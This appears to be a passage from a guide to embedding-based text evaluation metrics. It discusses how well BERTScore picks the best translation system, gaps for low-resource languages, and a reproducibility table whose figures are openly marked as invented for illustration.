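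Translation from English to Turkish does test Turkish text, and the results show that a high correlation with human ratings may not be enough to identify the best system. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 artificial systems from a pool of 10,000 and checked whether BERTScore gave its highest score to the system that people rated highest. F1 had a correlation of 0.910 across the pool but identified the best system 3.1% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. Precision had a similar correlation, 0.936, but succeeded 37.2% of the time. For English to German, F1 succeeded 70.3% of the time.

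Recent evidence on low-resource languages is limited. In the 2025 WMT competition, BERTScore had no reference translations for Maasai, and its average over 14 language pairs could hide a failure in Bhojpuri. Before relying on a score in such a language, a developer should compare it with at least a small sample of human ratings.

### A report that another laboratory could repeat

Suppose a team scores 500 English news summaries, each against one reference. The table shows what the team could publish. Its results and version details are invented for this example.

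| | BERTScore | MoverScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | bert-score 0.3.13, Transformers 4.30.2 | Original code, with a link to the exact version | Original code, with a link to the exact version |
| Model | RoBERTa-large, layer 17 | BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, last five layers | BART-large fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail |
| Score | F1, rescaled with the package's English baseline | 1 − distance, single words | Summary given article, average per token, no prompt |
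| Word weights | Equal | Idf, separately from the 500 summaries and 500 references | Equal |
| Text changes | Single spaces only | No punctuation, no stopwords (153-word list), first word pieces only | None |
| Length | Limit 510 tokens, no texts cut | Limit 510 tokens, no texts cut | Limit 1,024 tokens, 61 articles cut |
| Average | 0.331 (0.887 before rescaling) | 0.580 | −1.420 |

The team should also publish the articles, summaries, references and individual scores. If another laboratory gets a different average, it can look for the cause in the texts whose scores differ.
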